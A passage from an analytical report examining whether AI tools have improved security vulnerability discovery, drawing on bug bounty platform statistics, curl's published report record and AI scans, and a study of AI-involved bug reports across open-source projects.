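Later statements from HackerOne are more optimistic but less precise. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, told the Financial Times in May that the platform had recently seen more "higher quality" reports made with AI. In a November update, Lee said the ratio of useful reports to noise was improving but gave no number. By then HackerOne was requiring researchers on bounty programmes to verify their identity, so some of the improvement may come from shutting people out.

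The boldest claim comes from Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis, who writes in *Needle problem?* (2026) that signal and noise have both grown tenfold. No platform has published anything close to a tenfold increase in valid reports, though the claim may fairly describe how triage feels.

### Wordfence's count of AI-assisted reports

The share of Wordfence reports with declared AI use rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the next spring. Total volume grew 453% over nearly the same period. Together, these figures suggest that reports with declared AI use increased roughly 23-fold, while the number of other reports about doubled.

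Wordfence (2025) received 486 submissions in October 2025. If 16% of them involved AI, the same share as in November, about 80 were AI-assisted and 410 were not. An increase of 453% would bring the total to about 2,700 a month. If 66% of those involved AI, roughly 1,800 would be AI-assisted and 900 would not.

| Reports per month (approximate) | October 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher declared AI use | 80 | 1,800 |
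| Researcher declared no AI use | 410 | 900 |
| All reports | 486 | 2,700 |

So AI-assisted reports grew more than twentyfold, but reports without declared AI use also about doubled. (Wordfence also describes the growth as "more than 4X". If it meant that volume was 4.5 times the October level, reports without declared AI use would still have risen by about 80%.) The starting point is rough because the 16% comes from a month later, when volume may already have been higher.

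The doubling could mean that the programme attracted more people or more effort for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case AI accounts for most of the growth but not all of it. Or some researchers may have used AI and not said so. Wordfence argues that nobody has a reason to misreport, since it pays the same either way. Researchers could still have a reputational reason, because after reading a year of complaints about AI slop, they might well worry that triagers will judge a report more harshly if it declares AI use.

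Wordfence doesn't break down the share of valid submissions by AI use, so its figures show how quickly researchers adopted AI, but not whether it made them better at finding vulnerabilities. Wordfence now uses AI agents to keep up with triage.

### Volume against valid reports and payouts

HackerOne's published totals allow a rough check on its steady 25%. It counted about 85,000 valid reports in 2025, up 7% from the year before. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026.

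If the 85,000 covers the calendar year, both periods include the second half of 2025, so the difference between their totals shows that the first half of 2026 had about 7,200 more valid reports than the first half of 2025. If the 2025 reports were spread evenly over the year, valid reports rose 17%, from 42,500 to about 49,700. An uneven spread would change the increase only slightly, to 19% if 45% of the 2025 reports came in the first half, or 15% if 55% did.

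Payouts appear at first to follow a similar pattern. HackerOne's programmes paid $89.1 million from July 2025 to June 2026, 10% more than the $81 million in the previous annual report. Payouts grew 13% the year before, so the annual totals show no acceleration.

The annual total hides a change partway through the year, however. In an interview with Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Sprague said that payouts in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than a year earlier and that growth accelerated in the third quarter. If half of the $81 million fell in the first half of 2025, the pattern was roughly this:

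| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 42,500 | 42,500 | 49,700 | +17% |
| Payouts | $40.5 million | $38 million | $51 million | +26% |

On these estimates, payouts were flat or slightly down in the second half of 2025, and then jumped. That timing fits the February models much better than the 10% figure suggests. Valid reports also rose 17%, well above the 7% growth of 2025. Bug hunting did improve in early 2026, or at least more vulnerabilities reached the programmes.

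Valid reports grew by 17%, still far less than volume. If volume matched the previous year's in January and was 76% higher from February to June, a steady valid share should have produced about 27,000 additional valid reports in the first half of 2026. The published totals allow for about 7,200. At that volume, 17% growth in valid reports would have lowered the valid share from 25% to about 18%. HackerOne's steady 25% and its two annual totals therefore can't both be taken at face value.

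One possible reason is delay, since a report that arrived in June may not have had a verdict when HackerOne compiled its figures. Delay could explain the whole gap of nearly 20,000 valid reports only if about 79,000 additional reports were undecided at the end of June, or around seven weeks of arrivals at the higher rate. A backlog that size would be large but possible for a platform whose volume had just doubled. Lee reports that triage throughput in October was about 2.4 times its level a year earlier, which suggests that staff and software had caught up with the inflow by then. He also says that 92% of new critical reports got a verdict within 24 hours that month, so any remaining delay should mostly affect less serious flaws. The faster growth of payouts in the third quarter is consistent with either a backlog of good reports clearing or researchers finding more flaws.

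Duplicates could explain as much or more. HackerOne hasn't said whether its 25% includes them. If it does, and the annual totals don't, the figures don't conflict. Correct reports could have risen by 76% while distinct vulnerabilities rose by 17%, with the difference made up of flaws that someone else had already reported. Bugcrowd's records from the pandemic show the same pattern, and it may be recurring. Lee says programmes that include open-source code have seen especially high volumes, partly because several researchers run AI scanners over the same code and get the same results. According to HackerOne's annual report, reports of vulnerabilities in source code tripled in a year.

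Lower rewards are a weaker explanation. Payouts in the first half of 2026 grew faster than valid reports, so the average payment per valid report rose by about 8% on the estimates above. Sprague expects routine findings to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find, and programmes may already be cutting their lowest rewards. If so, the cuts were too small to lower the average, or better findings offset them. In HackerOne's survey of 408 active researchers, 68% said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties. That shift would also raise the average, but the survey result is self-reported.

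The average payout per valid report is also a poor measure of how much programmes pay for bugs. HackerOne runs some programmes that offer no bounty. If the count of valid reports includes reports to those programmes, a shift in activity from unpaid to paid programmes would raise the average even if rewards stayed the same.

New targets could also account for some of the growth. Sprague says that the number of programmes covering AI products doubled in two years and that valid reports of flaws in those products rose 222%. But HackerOne's 2025 press release announced a 210% rise in AI vulnerability reports and a 270% rise in programmes covering AI, both over roughly one year. If those figures were comparable with Sprague's, reports of AI flaws would have hardly grown in the year to June 2026, and the number of programmes covering AI would have fallen by almost half. Such a fall is hard to believe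 during an AI boom, so HackerOne has probably changed what it counts. It is therefore unclear how much of the 2026 increase came from new AI targets.

In the first half of 2026, the number of reports on HackerOne most likely grew by roughly 60% to 80%, while distinct, valid findings grew by between 15% and 20%, with perhaps more still in triage. That would be a real gain in findings, but with far more reports to read. These figures don't measure findings per hour.

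### Payouts in cryptocurrency programmes

Immunefi, a bug bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). It paid for about 140 bugs a month, at an average of around $16,000 each.

The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026) gives $2.32 million in payouts for July and an 18% rise in confirmed and paid reports. It also gives Immunefi's count of "threats prevented" through its bounties, which was 339 in May, 317 in June and 374 in July. That count also rose 18% from June to July, so it is presumably the number of confirmed and paid reports.

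The May and June figures add up to 656, which would leave only 181 of the half-year's 837 bugs for January to April. Either the monthly number of valid bugs rose more than sevenfold in May, or "valid bugs" and "threats prevented" are different things. The second explanation seems more likely given the payouts. Immunefi paid an average of $2.24 million a month in the first half of the year and $2.32 million in July, an increase of only 4%. One month is weak evidence, because a single critical finding can account for a large part of a month's total in this market, but a sevenfold rise in real vulnerabilities should have increased payouts by more than that.

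## What does curl's public record show?

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers files over the internet, publish the vulnerability reports they receive, valid or not, once they have dealt with them. Outsiders can therefore check curl's record, which they can't do with the totals that HackerOne and its competitors publish. The maintainers also issue their own CVEs, one for each distinct vulnerability they confirm, so duplicate reports don't inflate the CVE count. Curl is in phones, cars and televisions, and Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates that there are thirty billion copies.

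Nearly all the figures come from Stenberg, who has no obvious reason to flatter AI tools. He spent much of 2025 complaining about AI slop reports. In *ignore the slop*, he writes that these have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026, and that the project's new problem is the large number of good reports. The AI company CodeRabbit sponsors curl with $1,000 a month, according to his *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026, but that is little compared with the trouble the reports have caused him.

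### Slop and genuine findings in 2025

The project began paying for vulnerabilities in 2019. Over the next six years it received 520 reports, according to Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*. The team confirmed 78 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities, classed another 104 as ordinary bugs, and marked only 11 as AI slop.

Then the number of reports doubled, from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of January 2, 2026. By July 2025, about a fifth of the year's reports were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours, on every report. Since only about one report in twenty was valid, the team spent at least 30 person-hours for each vulnerability it confirmed.

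As of May 2025, Stenberg had not seen a valid report made with AI's help. The first accurate one arrived on 11 August from the team behind Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Stenberg couldn't tell how much of the work the agent had done, and said the exchange with the reporters felt very human.

In mid-September Joshua Rogers, who had earlier handled Opera's bug bounty, reported a flaw in curl's support for a secure form of FTP login. The flaw was real, but the feature was so broken that nobody could have reached the flaw, and the maintainers deleted the feature. Rogers then sent them a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. They made about 50 fixes from that list, and he sent two more lists, with 47 and 158 entries. Meanwhile Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI analyser, reported a genuine vulnerability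 and sent two shorter lists.

Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of October 17, 2025 that the maintainers had worked through 809 entries from the two tools and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120. Most of the entries concerned mixed-up variables, small memory leaks and similar mistakes, so the tools mainly helped find ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. In May 2026 he wrote that AI scans had led to 200–300 fixes, of which "probably a dozen or more" were for vulnerabilities.

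Even so, the lists surprised him, because the project already ran several conventional analysers and fixed everything they flagged. He thinks the AI tools did better mainly because they can read code without first building the program. Users can build curl in countless configurations for different systems, and a conventional analyser checks only the one being built. The AI tools therefore examined a lot of code that other tools had rarely checked. They also compared the code with its comments and the rules of the protocols it implements. For example, a client using the old file-transfer protocol TFTP should keep to one server address throughout a transfer, and one tool found that curl didn't.

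For months, curl received good AI-assisted reports and slop at the same time. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of December 13, 2025 says that all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. In the same week, two of the six new reports were clearly slop. The difference presumably depended on the tools and on whether anyone competent had checked the output before sending it.

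*A curl 2025 review* (Stenberg, 2025) counts nine vulnerabilities that the project published that year. That is just under 5% of 181 reports, which matches the usual figure of below 5% for the valid share. By 2 January 2026 the team had confirmed six more, which it published a week later. Most or all of these must have come from reports sent in 2025, and including them would raise the valid share to about 8%. Report quality may therefore have started to recover before the project changed anything.

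### What ending the payments did

The bounty ended on 1 February 2026. The project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026 mentions fewer reports, some of them still slop, and one confirmed vulnerability that had been in the code for more than twenty years. Two weeks later, *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that the inflow had "dried out substantially", though Stenberg suspected that some people hadn't found the new address. GitHub's system also lacked features the team wanted, such as a way to publish invalid reports. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying bounties.

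Reports then came in faster than ever, at about double the 2025 rate by late April. Of these, 15–16% were valid, the same share as in 2024 or slightly higher. In his *Daniel's week* email of April 18, 2026, Stenberg reported an average of one report every 20 hours.

Asked what the project had changed to bring this about, bagder (2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the bounty had ended a month earlier. That probably drove away people who had been submitting chatbot output in the hope of a reward, which would raise the share of valid reports.

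However, getting fewer junk reports wouldn't raise the number of valid ones. Suppose that 9 of the 181 reports in 2025 were valid, and that the end of payments removed only junk. The valid share would then have reached 15% only if the total had fallen to about 60 reports a year, 9 of them valid. Instead, the project was receiving reports at a rate of about 400 a year, about 60 of them valid. If the end of payments had been the main reason for February's lull, the lull should have continued in March.

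Maintainers of more than two dozen other open-source projects told Stenberg in an informal poll they were seeing the same trend, and presumably few of them had just ended a bounty. The timing also fits the jump in submissions that the bounty platforms date to February.

Higher pay can't explain the rise at curl. By July 2025, the bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities in about six years, or roughly $1,100 each. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed 81 more between January and November 2026. For most of that time, curl offered no payment. Researchers still had other reasons to report, since a CVE in such a well-known program is good for a researcher's reputation and good advertising for a company that sells AI scanning.

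### More vulnerabilities in the same code

| Period | Reports (yearly rate) | Valid share | Valid reports (yearly rate, approximate) | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | About 15% | 13 | Low or medium |
| 2025 | 181 | 5–8% | 9–15 | Low or medium |
| March to May 2026 | About 400 | 15–16% | 60 | Low or medium |
| August to November 2026 | Hundreds in a few months | Above 11% | Not known | One high, the rest low or medium |

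The share of reports that describe vulnerabilities has only returned to its old level, but the share that describe any real mistake has risen well above its own. In the first six years of the bounty, vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs together made up 35% of reports. In 2026, before the November scan described below, they made up nearly 60%, with about 43% describing ordinary bugs and 15–16% describing vulnerabilities. The people and tools sending reports have become much better at finding mistakes, but not noticeably better at judging which ones matter for security.

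The higher valid share has also reduced the time spent checking reports for each confirmed vulnerability. If three people each spend half an hour on a report, the minimum checking time per vulnerability falls from 30 person-hours when 5% of reports are valid to about 10 when 15% are. But the total work has grown, because there are twice as many reports and each valid one also needs a patch and a published advisory. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

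The published CVEs show the increase most clearly. The project published nine in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026, which Stenberg notes is more than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. The total for 2023 and 2024 was therefore at most 26, consistent with the recent average of "maybe twelve per year" that Stenberg (2024) gave in *curl bug-bounty stats*. In April he expected close to 50 for 2026, and in June he raised that to more than 70.

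Researchers had little new code to search. In 2025, the main library grew by about 100 lines and the command-line tool by 1,150, in a codebase of roughly 175,000 lines. Many of the flaws are also old. curl's records for the October release include a leak of login details that dates back to version 7.10.8, from 2003.

The project has been getting stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, because AI tools keep finding odd combinations of options that no real application would use. Lower standards therefore did not inflate the count. The project can't ignore all low-severity flaws, since a reporter can appeal to the CVE Program and get an entry from someone else.

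More people or more hours could still explain part of the rise. Much of it comes from one company, AISLE, whose engineers found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over "the last year or so". That is about half of those the project published in that time, and more than any other person or group has ever found in curl. Rogers now works at AISLE, and curl's records credit him with at least six of the flaws fixed in October. Stenberg praises the skilled people behind AISLE's tool and says several of the company's engineers put in a lot of time and energy, but he doesn't say how many hours they worked.

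Stenberg said in May that he hadn't seen AI report any new type of vulnerability, only new instances of known types. He attributes only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 to memory errors that a safer programming language than C would probably have prevented. The others include passwords sent to the wrong server and connections reused for the wrong account. To recognise such a mistake, a tool has to work out what the program is supposed to do, because the program may not crash or show any other sign of trouble.

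### Mythos and the other scans

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos, the model behind the OpenBSD finding, was too good at finding vulnerabilities to release publicly right away. Anthropic offered Stenberg access through its programme for open-source maintainers, but he never received it, and someone who already had access scanned curl for him. The report he received on 6 May listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", a label that amused him because his team hadn't confirmed any of them yet.

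After several hours of checking, the team confirmed one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. The scan also reported about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the AI tools he had already used.

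In the same post, he wrote that AI analysers are "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. This is compatible with his opinion of Mythos, which he thinks wasn't far ahead of other AI tools.

Stenberg's evidence for the first opinion is strong, because the older analysers had been running on the same code for years. His evidence about Mythos is much weaker. As he acknowledges, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already gone through the code and removed many of the easier bugs, so a later tool would find less even if it were better. The evidence also comes from a single scan, and Stenberg didn't describe the prompts or budget of the person who ran it.

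That scan didn't report every vulnerability in the code. At least eight of the vulnerabilities the project fixed in October dated from 2024 or earlier, so they were present when Mythos scanned the code in May. All eight were of low severity. Mythos may have missed them, or whoever set up the scan may have asked only for high-confidence findings.

A few weeks later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had a similar result with a different company's tools. The engineer spent a week on curl in a collaboration with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. The curl team treated one as a vulnerability, and the rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms.

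The largest batch came in November from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that periodically scans important open-source projects. A curl maintainer had signed the project up in late October. Early on 5 November, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low.

| Scan | Claimed | Upheld as vulnerabilities | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE lists, autumn 2025 | 809 possible problems | Not counted separately | About 15% of all entries led to a fix |
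| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 vulnerabilities | 1, low | 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| Trail of Bits and OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 | Bugs, unclear documentation, a few false alarms |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5, all low | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

Of the 45 findings in the November batch, 41 were real mistakes, including 5 vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. Following the advice in the one completely wrong finding would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. The team might have accepted some of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier, when its standard for low severity was less strict.

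The batch still created a lot of work for the maintainers. They had 41 problems to fix, most of the suggested patches needed human effort, and the reports were very long. No user had ever complained about these bugs. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if later batches are as trivial.

### The July pause and the October release

curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. One person emailed Stenberg anyway, and he ignored the email. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) and the posts around it report that no emergency followed, no commercial user bought a support contract out of worry, and the team came back rested. Stenberg couldn't yet rule out that attackers had taken advantage of the pause, though he thought it unlikely.

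The pause distorts the figures for individual releases. According to Stenberg's *Release presentation*, the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record at the time, with four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. Early September's release fixed nine, and October's fixed 22. The number more than doubled in the six weeks between those two releases, but researchers may just have been holding their July findings until the team reopened. Comparisons became harder again in late October, when a new policy required researchers to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub. The team now marks any sent to HackerOne as informative and closes them, so HackerOne's outcomes no longer give a reliable count of genuine curl vulnerabilities.

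One of October's 22 flaws was more serious than any found in curl in the previous three years. While sending a file over HTTP/2, a common web protocol, curl could keep using memory it had already released. A malicious server could put its own data in that memory and, in the worst case, run its own code on the user's machine. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical because the attack depended on so many details of the user's system that a crash was much more likely.

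Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with OSS-Scanner and reported it on 15 September, about six weeks before curl joined the service. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. Stenberg only presumes that the scanner uses Anthropic's models, but this is a safe guess because curl's records list "Luna with Claude" as the finder of another of October's flaws. The finding was therefore AI-assisted and probably AI-discovered. Neither Stenberg nor curl's records show how much Tong directed the search or how many other leads she discarded.

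The same service that found the worst flaw in years also sent the 45 mostly trivial claims in November. By then the maintainers had fixed the serious flaw and AISLE's latest findings, so there was less left to find. Tong's report, which Stenberg called awesome, was also detailed and included a complete demonstration, whereas the November batch was sent automatically. Having an expert select what to report may have made as much difference as the model.

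Anthropic's earlier Mythos scan covered HTTP/2, and its report listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities. If the mistake was already in the code in May, the scan missed it.

### Where curl is unusual

The curl record is weak evidence of a step change as defined here, which counts serious vulnerabilities. The project published two high-severity CVEs between 2021 and 2025 and one in 2026. At the earlier rate, about a third of years would have at least one by chance. But the number of low- and medium-severity flaws rose far too much to be explained by chance. The curl team assigns its own severity labels instead of using CVSS.

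Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl. AISLE's work was the fifth official outside audit, and the maintainers have spent decades removing the mistakes most useful to attackers. The scarcity of serious flaws may be due more to that work than to the limits of AI. Stenberg expects projects that have never run an AI scan to find huge numbers of problems, and some could be much worse than curl's.

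Because curl is famous, it probably also gets more scans than an ordinary program. AISLE, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all taken part in searching it for vulnerabilities, and finding one there makes a good announcement. A small project with one maintainer may not get that attention, and if it did, it might not have anyone to sort the five vulnerabilities from the forty other claims.

Judging mainly by their length and wording, Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. If he is right, curl's current figures no longer include an unassisted group for comparison. They also can't separate researchers who used AI to find a flaw from those who used it only to write one up.

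## Which uses of AI go with valid reports?

If AI is now involved in every curl report, the project's recent figures can't show what difference AI makes. Most open-source projects still get plenty of reports with no sign of AI. *Copilot or Culprit?* compares such reports with those that show signs of AI, across 101 projects from January 2024 to September 2026. Most of the 120,918 reports concern ordinary bugs, so the paper is better evidence about what makes an AI-involved report accurate than about the search for vulnerabilities.

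### How the researchers identified AI use

The researchers, most of them at the University of Hong Kong, started with the 100 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in each of eight programming languages. They kept projects that had 500 to 4,000 issues (public entries for bugs, questions and requests) over the whole period and at least one new issue in 2026. That left 376 projects. The researchers drew 100 at random and added the Linux kernel. The upper limit stops a few huge projects from dominating the results, but it also excludes any project that AI-written reports pushed past 4,000 issues.

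A language model, GLM 5.3, removed feature requests and support questions, then labelled each bug report based on its text and the discussion below it. In this study, "AI-assisted" covers only bugs that a person ran into first, a narrower meaning than in the sections above. AI-discovered bugs form a separate group. A small third group, "suspected", contains reports that maintainers thought were AI-generated but did not confirm. The researchers call all three groups "AI-involved". They label the remaining reports "other", including any whose writers used AI but left no trace of it.

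The model also read the maintainers' replies and classified the reports as valid, invalid or uncertain. "Valid" means a maintainer confirmed a bug of any kind, which is a much looser standard than a bounty programme's. Going by Stenberg's account of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner sent curl in November, 91% would be valid by this standard and 11% by a bounty programme's. Similarly, in *Documentation*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) wrote that automated tools had increased the number of security reports, most of which should have been handled as regular bugs.

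To check the labels, the researchers had a second model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, annotate the whole dataset under the same instructions, and three people settled the disagreements. This check misses mistakes that both models make. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) measured how often models share a mistake on a different task, in which four models searched company filings for financial limits set by lenders. Of the filings in which all four found no such limit, about one in twenty did state one. Every miss in the sample came from rules the models shared, such as those determining which passages they received. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models.

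AI-involved reports are so rare that even a few misses per hundred reports would noticeably change the count. The study identified 3,000 AI-involved reports, but if both models overlooked visible AI use in just 1% of the others, the true number would be nearly 4,200.

### Growth since 2024

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-involved reports | 292 | 769 | 1,939 |
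| Share of all bug reports | 0.7% | 1.9% | 8.3% in the third quarter |
| AI-discovered reports | 1 | 23 | 372 |
| Accounts sending AI-involved reports | 259 | 708 | 1,385 |
| Projects receiving them | 55 | 87 | 99 |

Reports of bugs discovered by AI grew fastest. By September 2026, AI was involved in 11.1% of bug reports and had discovered the bug in nearly a quarter of those, or about 2.6% of all reports. AI-involved reports also spread across projects, with the five most active projects receiving 71% of them in 2024 and 22% in 2026. Hardly any accounts sent AI-involved reports in more than one year, since the yearly account counts add up to only 36 more than the 2,316 distinct accounts in the whole period.

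The researchers describe the total number of bug reports as relatively stable. Their rounded percentages are consistent with a rise of up to nearly half in the monthly average between 2024 and 2026, but even that would be far less than the growth on HackerOne. Ordinary bug reports usually earn nothing, which may be why people don't send them in bulk. The limit of 4,000 issues would also have hidden some of the worst floods of reports.

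About 52% of AI-discovered bugs came from reading source code, compared with 7% of AI-assisted bugs and 6% of the rest. About 70% of AI-assisted reports began with someone using the software normally, as did 66% of other reports. The typical AI-assisted report therefore comes from a user who asked a model about a program failure.

### Valid, invalid and undecided reports

| | Valid | Invalid | No clear verdict | Valid share of decided reports |
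|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered (396) | 26% | 12% | 62% | 68% |
| AI-assisted (2,508) | 32% | 21% | 47% | 61% |
| Suspected (96) | 23% | 36% | 41% | 39% |
| All AI-involved (3,000) | 31% | 20% | 49% | 61% |
| Other (117,918) | 29% | 28% | 43% | 51% |

In these raw figures, the share of decided reports found valid is ten percentage points higher for AI-involved reports than for others. This gap may partly reflect differences between projects, because people use AI more in some projects than in others, and some projects confirm bugs more readily. Python projects, for instance, received 24% of all reports but 48% of the AI-involved ones.

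Combining figures from different projects can mislead. In an invented example, project A confirms 80% of its reports and project B confirms 40%, whether or not AI was involved. Project A receives 75 AI-involved reports and 25 others, while project B receives 25 and 75. Across both projects, 70% of AI-involved reports are valid, compared with 50% of the others, even though AI made no difference within either project.

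The researchers therefore compared AI-involved reports only with other reports to the same project in the same quarter, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to project-quarters with more AI-involved reports. The ten-point lead became a deficit of 0.37 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When undecided reports are included in the total, the share of valid reports was 1.58 points lower for AI-involved reports, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.83 points lower to 1.17 points higher. Any overall advantage or disadvantage is probably small.

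The valid rate of AI-discovered reports was 10.92 percentage points lower than that of comparable reports, though the interval is wide (2.5 to 16.8 points). The gap comes from unresolved reports rather than rejections, since 62% of AI-discovered reports had no clear verdict and maintainers rejected only 12%. Among decided reports, the adjusted difference was 3.73 points and not statistically significant.

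The researchers blame neglect by maintainers, who replied to fewer than 20% of AI-discovered reports within 30 days. Of the 160 that were closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. A maintainer may see little reason to investigate a possible flaw that no user has run into, especially if nobody seems to vouch for the report.

That is plausible, but the verdicts come from maintainers' replies, so a report could also be "uncertain" because a maintainer fixed the bug and closed the report without saying so. Some reports were also recent. The researchers stopped collecting comments on 24 October, so a September report had less than eight weeks to get a verdict. Comparing reports from the same quarter removes most of this problem but not all, because AI-discovered reports were still increasing within the quarter.

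The confirmed total is small either way. About 101 AI-discovered reports were valid, or roughly 0.3% of all the valid reports in the study.

AI-assisted reports made more work for maintainers, who took on average about half an action more on each one than on comparable reports. Actions included testing the bug, reading the code and asking for information. The AI-assisted reports were usually more complete, but maintainers also asked more questions about them. The researchers attributed the extra questions to the work of separating what the reporter had seen from what the model had guessed.

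Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by an average of 4.89 percentage points a quarter, after adjusting for differences between projects and AI roles. The rise remains without the latest quarter, so it isn't just an effect of recent reports awaiting verdicts. Curl's valid share also recovered. But the share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict grew too, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, and the reports that do get verdicts may be the easiest to confirm.

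The trend also doesn't show whether quality improved gradually or jumped in February 2026, because the researchers fitted a straight line, which would slope upwards in either case. They fitted it only to AI-involved reports, so it doesn't show whether those reports improved relative to the others.

### Reproduction, diagnosis and writing

The researchers next asked which uses of AI went with valid reports, and they give the answers as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a report with a 50% chance of being valid has odds of 1, and one with an 80% chance has odds of 4. An odds ratio of 2.25 multiplies the odds, not the chance, by 2.25, so it would raise a 50% chance to 69% and an 80% chance to 90%.

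The estimates come from a statistical model of 68,773 reports with definite verdicts. The model accounts for the project, the quarter, the AI role, how the bug was found and how complete the report was.

| What AI did | Share of AI-assisted reports with a known use | Odds ratio (95% interval) | A 50% chance would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced or tested the bug | 13% | 2.25 (1.16–4.38) | 69% |
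| Diagnosed the cause | 56% | 1.42 (1.07–1.87) | 59% |
| Recommended a fix | 42% | 1.36 (1.02–1.82) | 58% |
| Wrote or edited the report | 33% | 1.05 (0.78–1.41) | 51% |
| Looked up information | 10% | 0.93 (0.72–1.20) | 48% |
| Supported debugging | 9% | 0.66 (0.39–1.12) | 40% |

Only reproduction and diagnosis are statistically significant after correcting for the many factors tested. Recommending a fix narrowly misses significance. Few people used AI for reproduction, so the interval for that use is wide. A 50% chance of a valid report would rise to 54% at the low end and 81% at the high end.

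These results don't show that asking an AI model to reproduce a bug makes the report more likely to be valid. People can only reproduce bugs that exist, and many who try and fail presumably never send a report. Reproduction would then raise the share of valid reports by filtering out false alarms, which would save maintainers a lot of time but wouldn't help anyone find more bugs. Reporters who test their claims may also be more skilled to begin with, and the statistical model doesn't control for experience.

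The 1.05 for AI writing means that it has no visible benefit beyond any improvement in completeness. The share of reports with every important detail was 8.7 points higher for AI-involved reports than for comparable ones. More complete reports were also more often valid, with an odds ratio of 1.59 for high completeness compared with medium. If AI writing helps by getting people to include missing details, that benefit is part of the model's estimate for completeness, not its estimate for writing.

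Using AI for reproduction also doesn't guarantee that the result works. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers (code or instructions meant to trigger the bug) that reporters said AI had generated. That is 23.53%, compared with 5.14% of other reproducers, and although the sample is small, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Maintainers used another 13 and asked for more information about the remaining 13. Stenberg is more positive about recent reports to curl, where he says AI often produces good reproducers and a job that used to be really complicated now takes "a prompt or two". The study's examples go back to 2024, so much weaker models may have produced some of them.

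A report can explain a real bug badly. In valid reports, whether or not the reporter used AI, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes.

The researchers also tested their own advice by submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. Each report included a small reproducer, which the submitters reran on the latest version of the software. Colleagues then checked whether the test had misused the program, and a named person answered the maintainers' questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the bugs (69.81%), rejected two and hadn't given a definite verdict on 14. The researchers compare this confirmation rate with their dataset, where 25.51% of AI-discovered reports were valid.

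Much of that difference may come from the choice of bugs. Fuzzing produces a failure that a maintainer can observe, but only 4% of the AI-discovered reports in the dataset came from fuzzing. Most came from reading code or from an unknown method. Of all decided fuzzing reports in the study, with or without AI, 73% were valid. The researchers' 37 out of 39 is still higher, but specialists who check each other's work would probably beat the average without any AI. The experiment shows that careful people can submit AI-discovered bugs without wasting much of the maintainers' time, but it can't show which precaution made the difference.

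### Why maintainers reject reports

Two reports of AI findings in the study show the difference between a plausible claim and a checked one. In January 2026, an automated security tool running Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent ten findings to Browser-use, a project that lets AI control a web browser. The tool labelled one attack "validated", assuming that an attacker could change a certain web address, but a project member replied that the address was fixed in the code. In March, someone told the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that Claude had noticed that a check for missing keys was the wrong way round. The reporter quoted the faulty logic and admitted to being no expert on the type of processor involved. A maintainer apologised and promised a fix and a test.

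Rejected AI-discovered reports were 14 percentage points more likely than other rejected reports to be rejected for incorrect technical claims. For AI-assisted reports, the largest difference was in bugs that maintainers couldn't reproduce, at about 4 points. About a quarter of invalid AI-involved reports described behaviour the developers intended, and 23% were out of scope.

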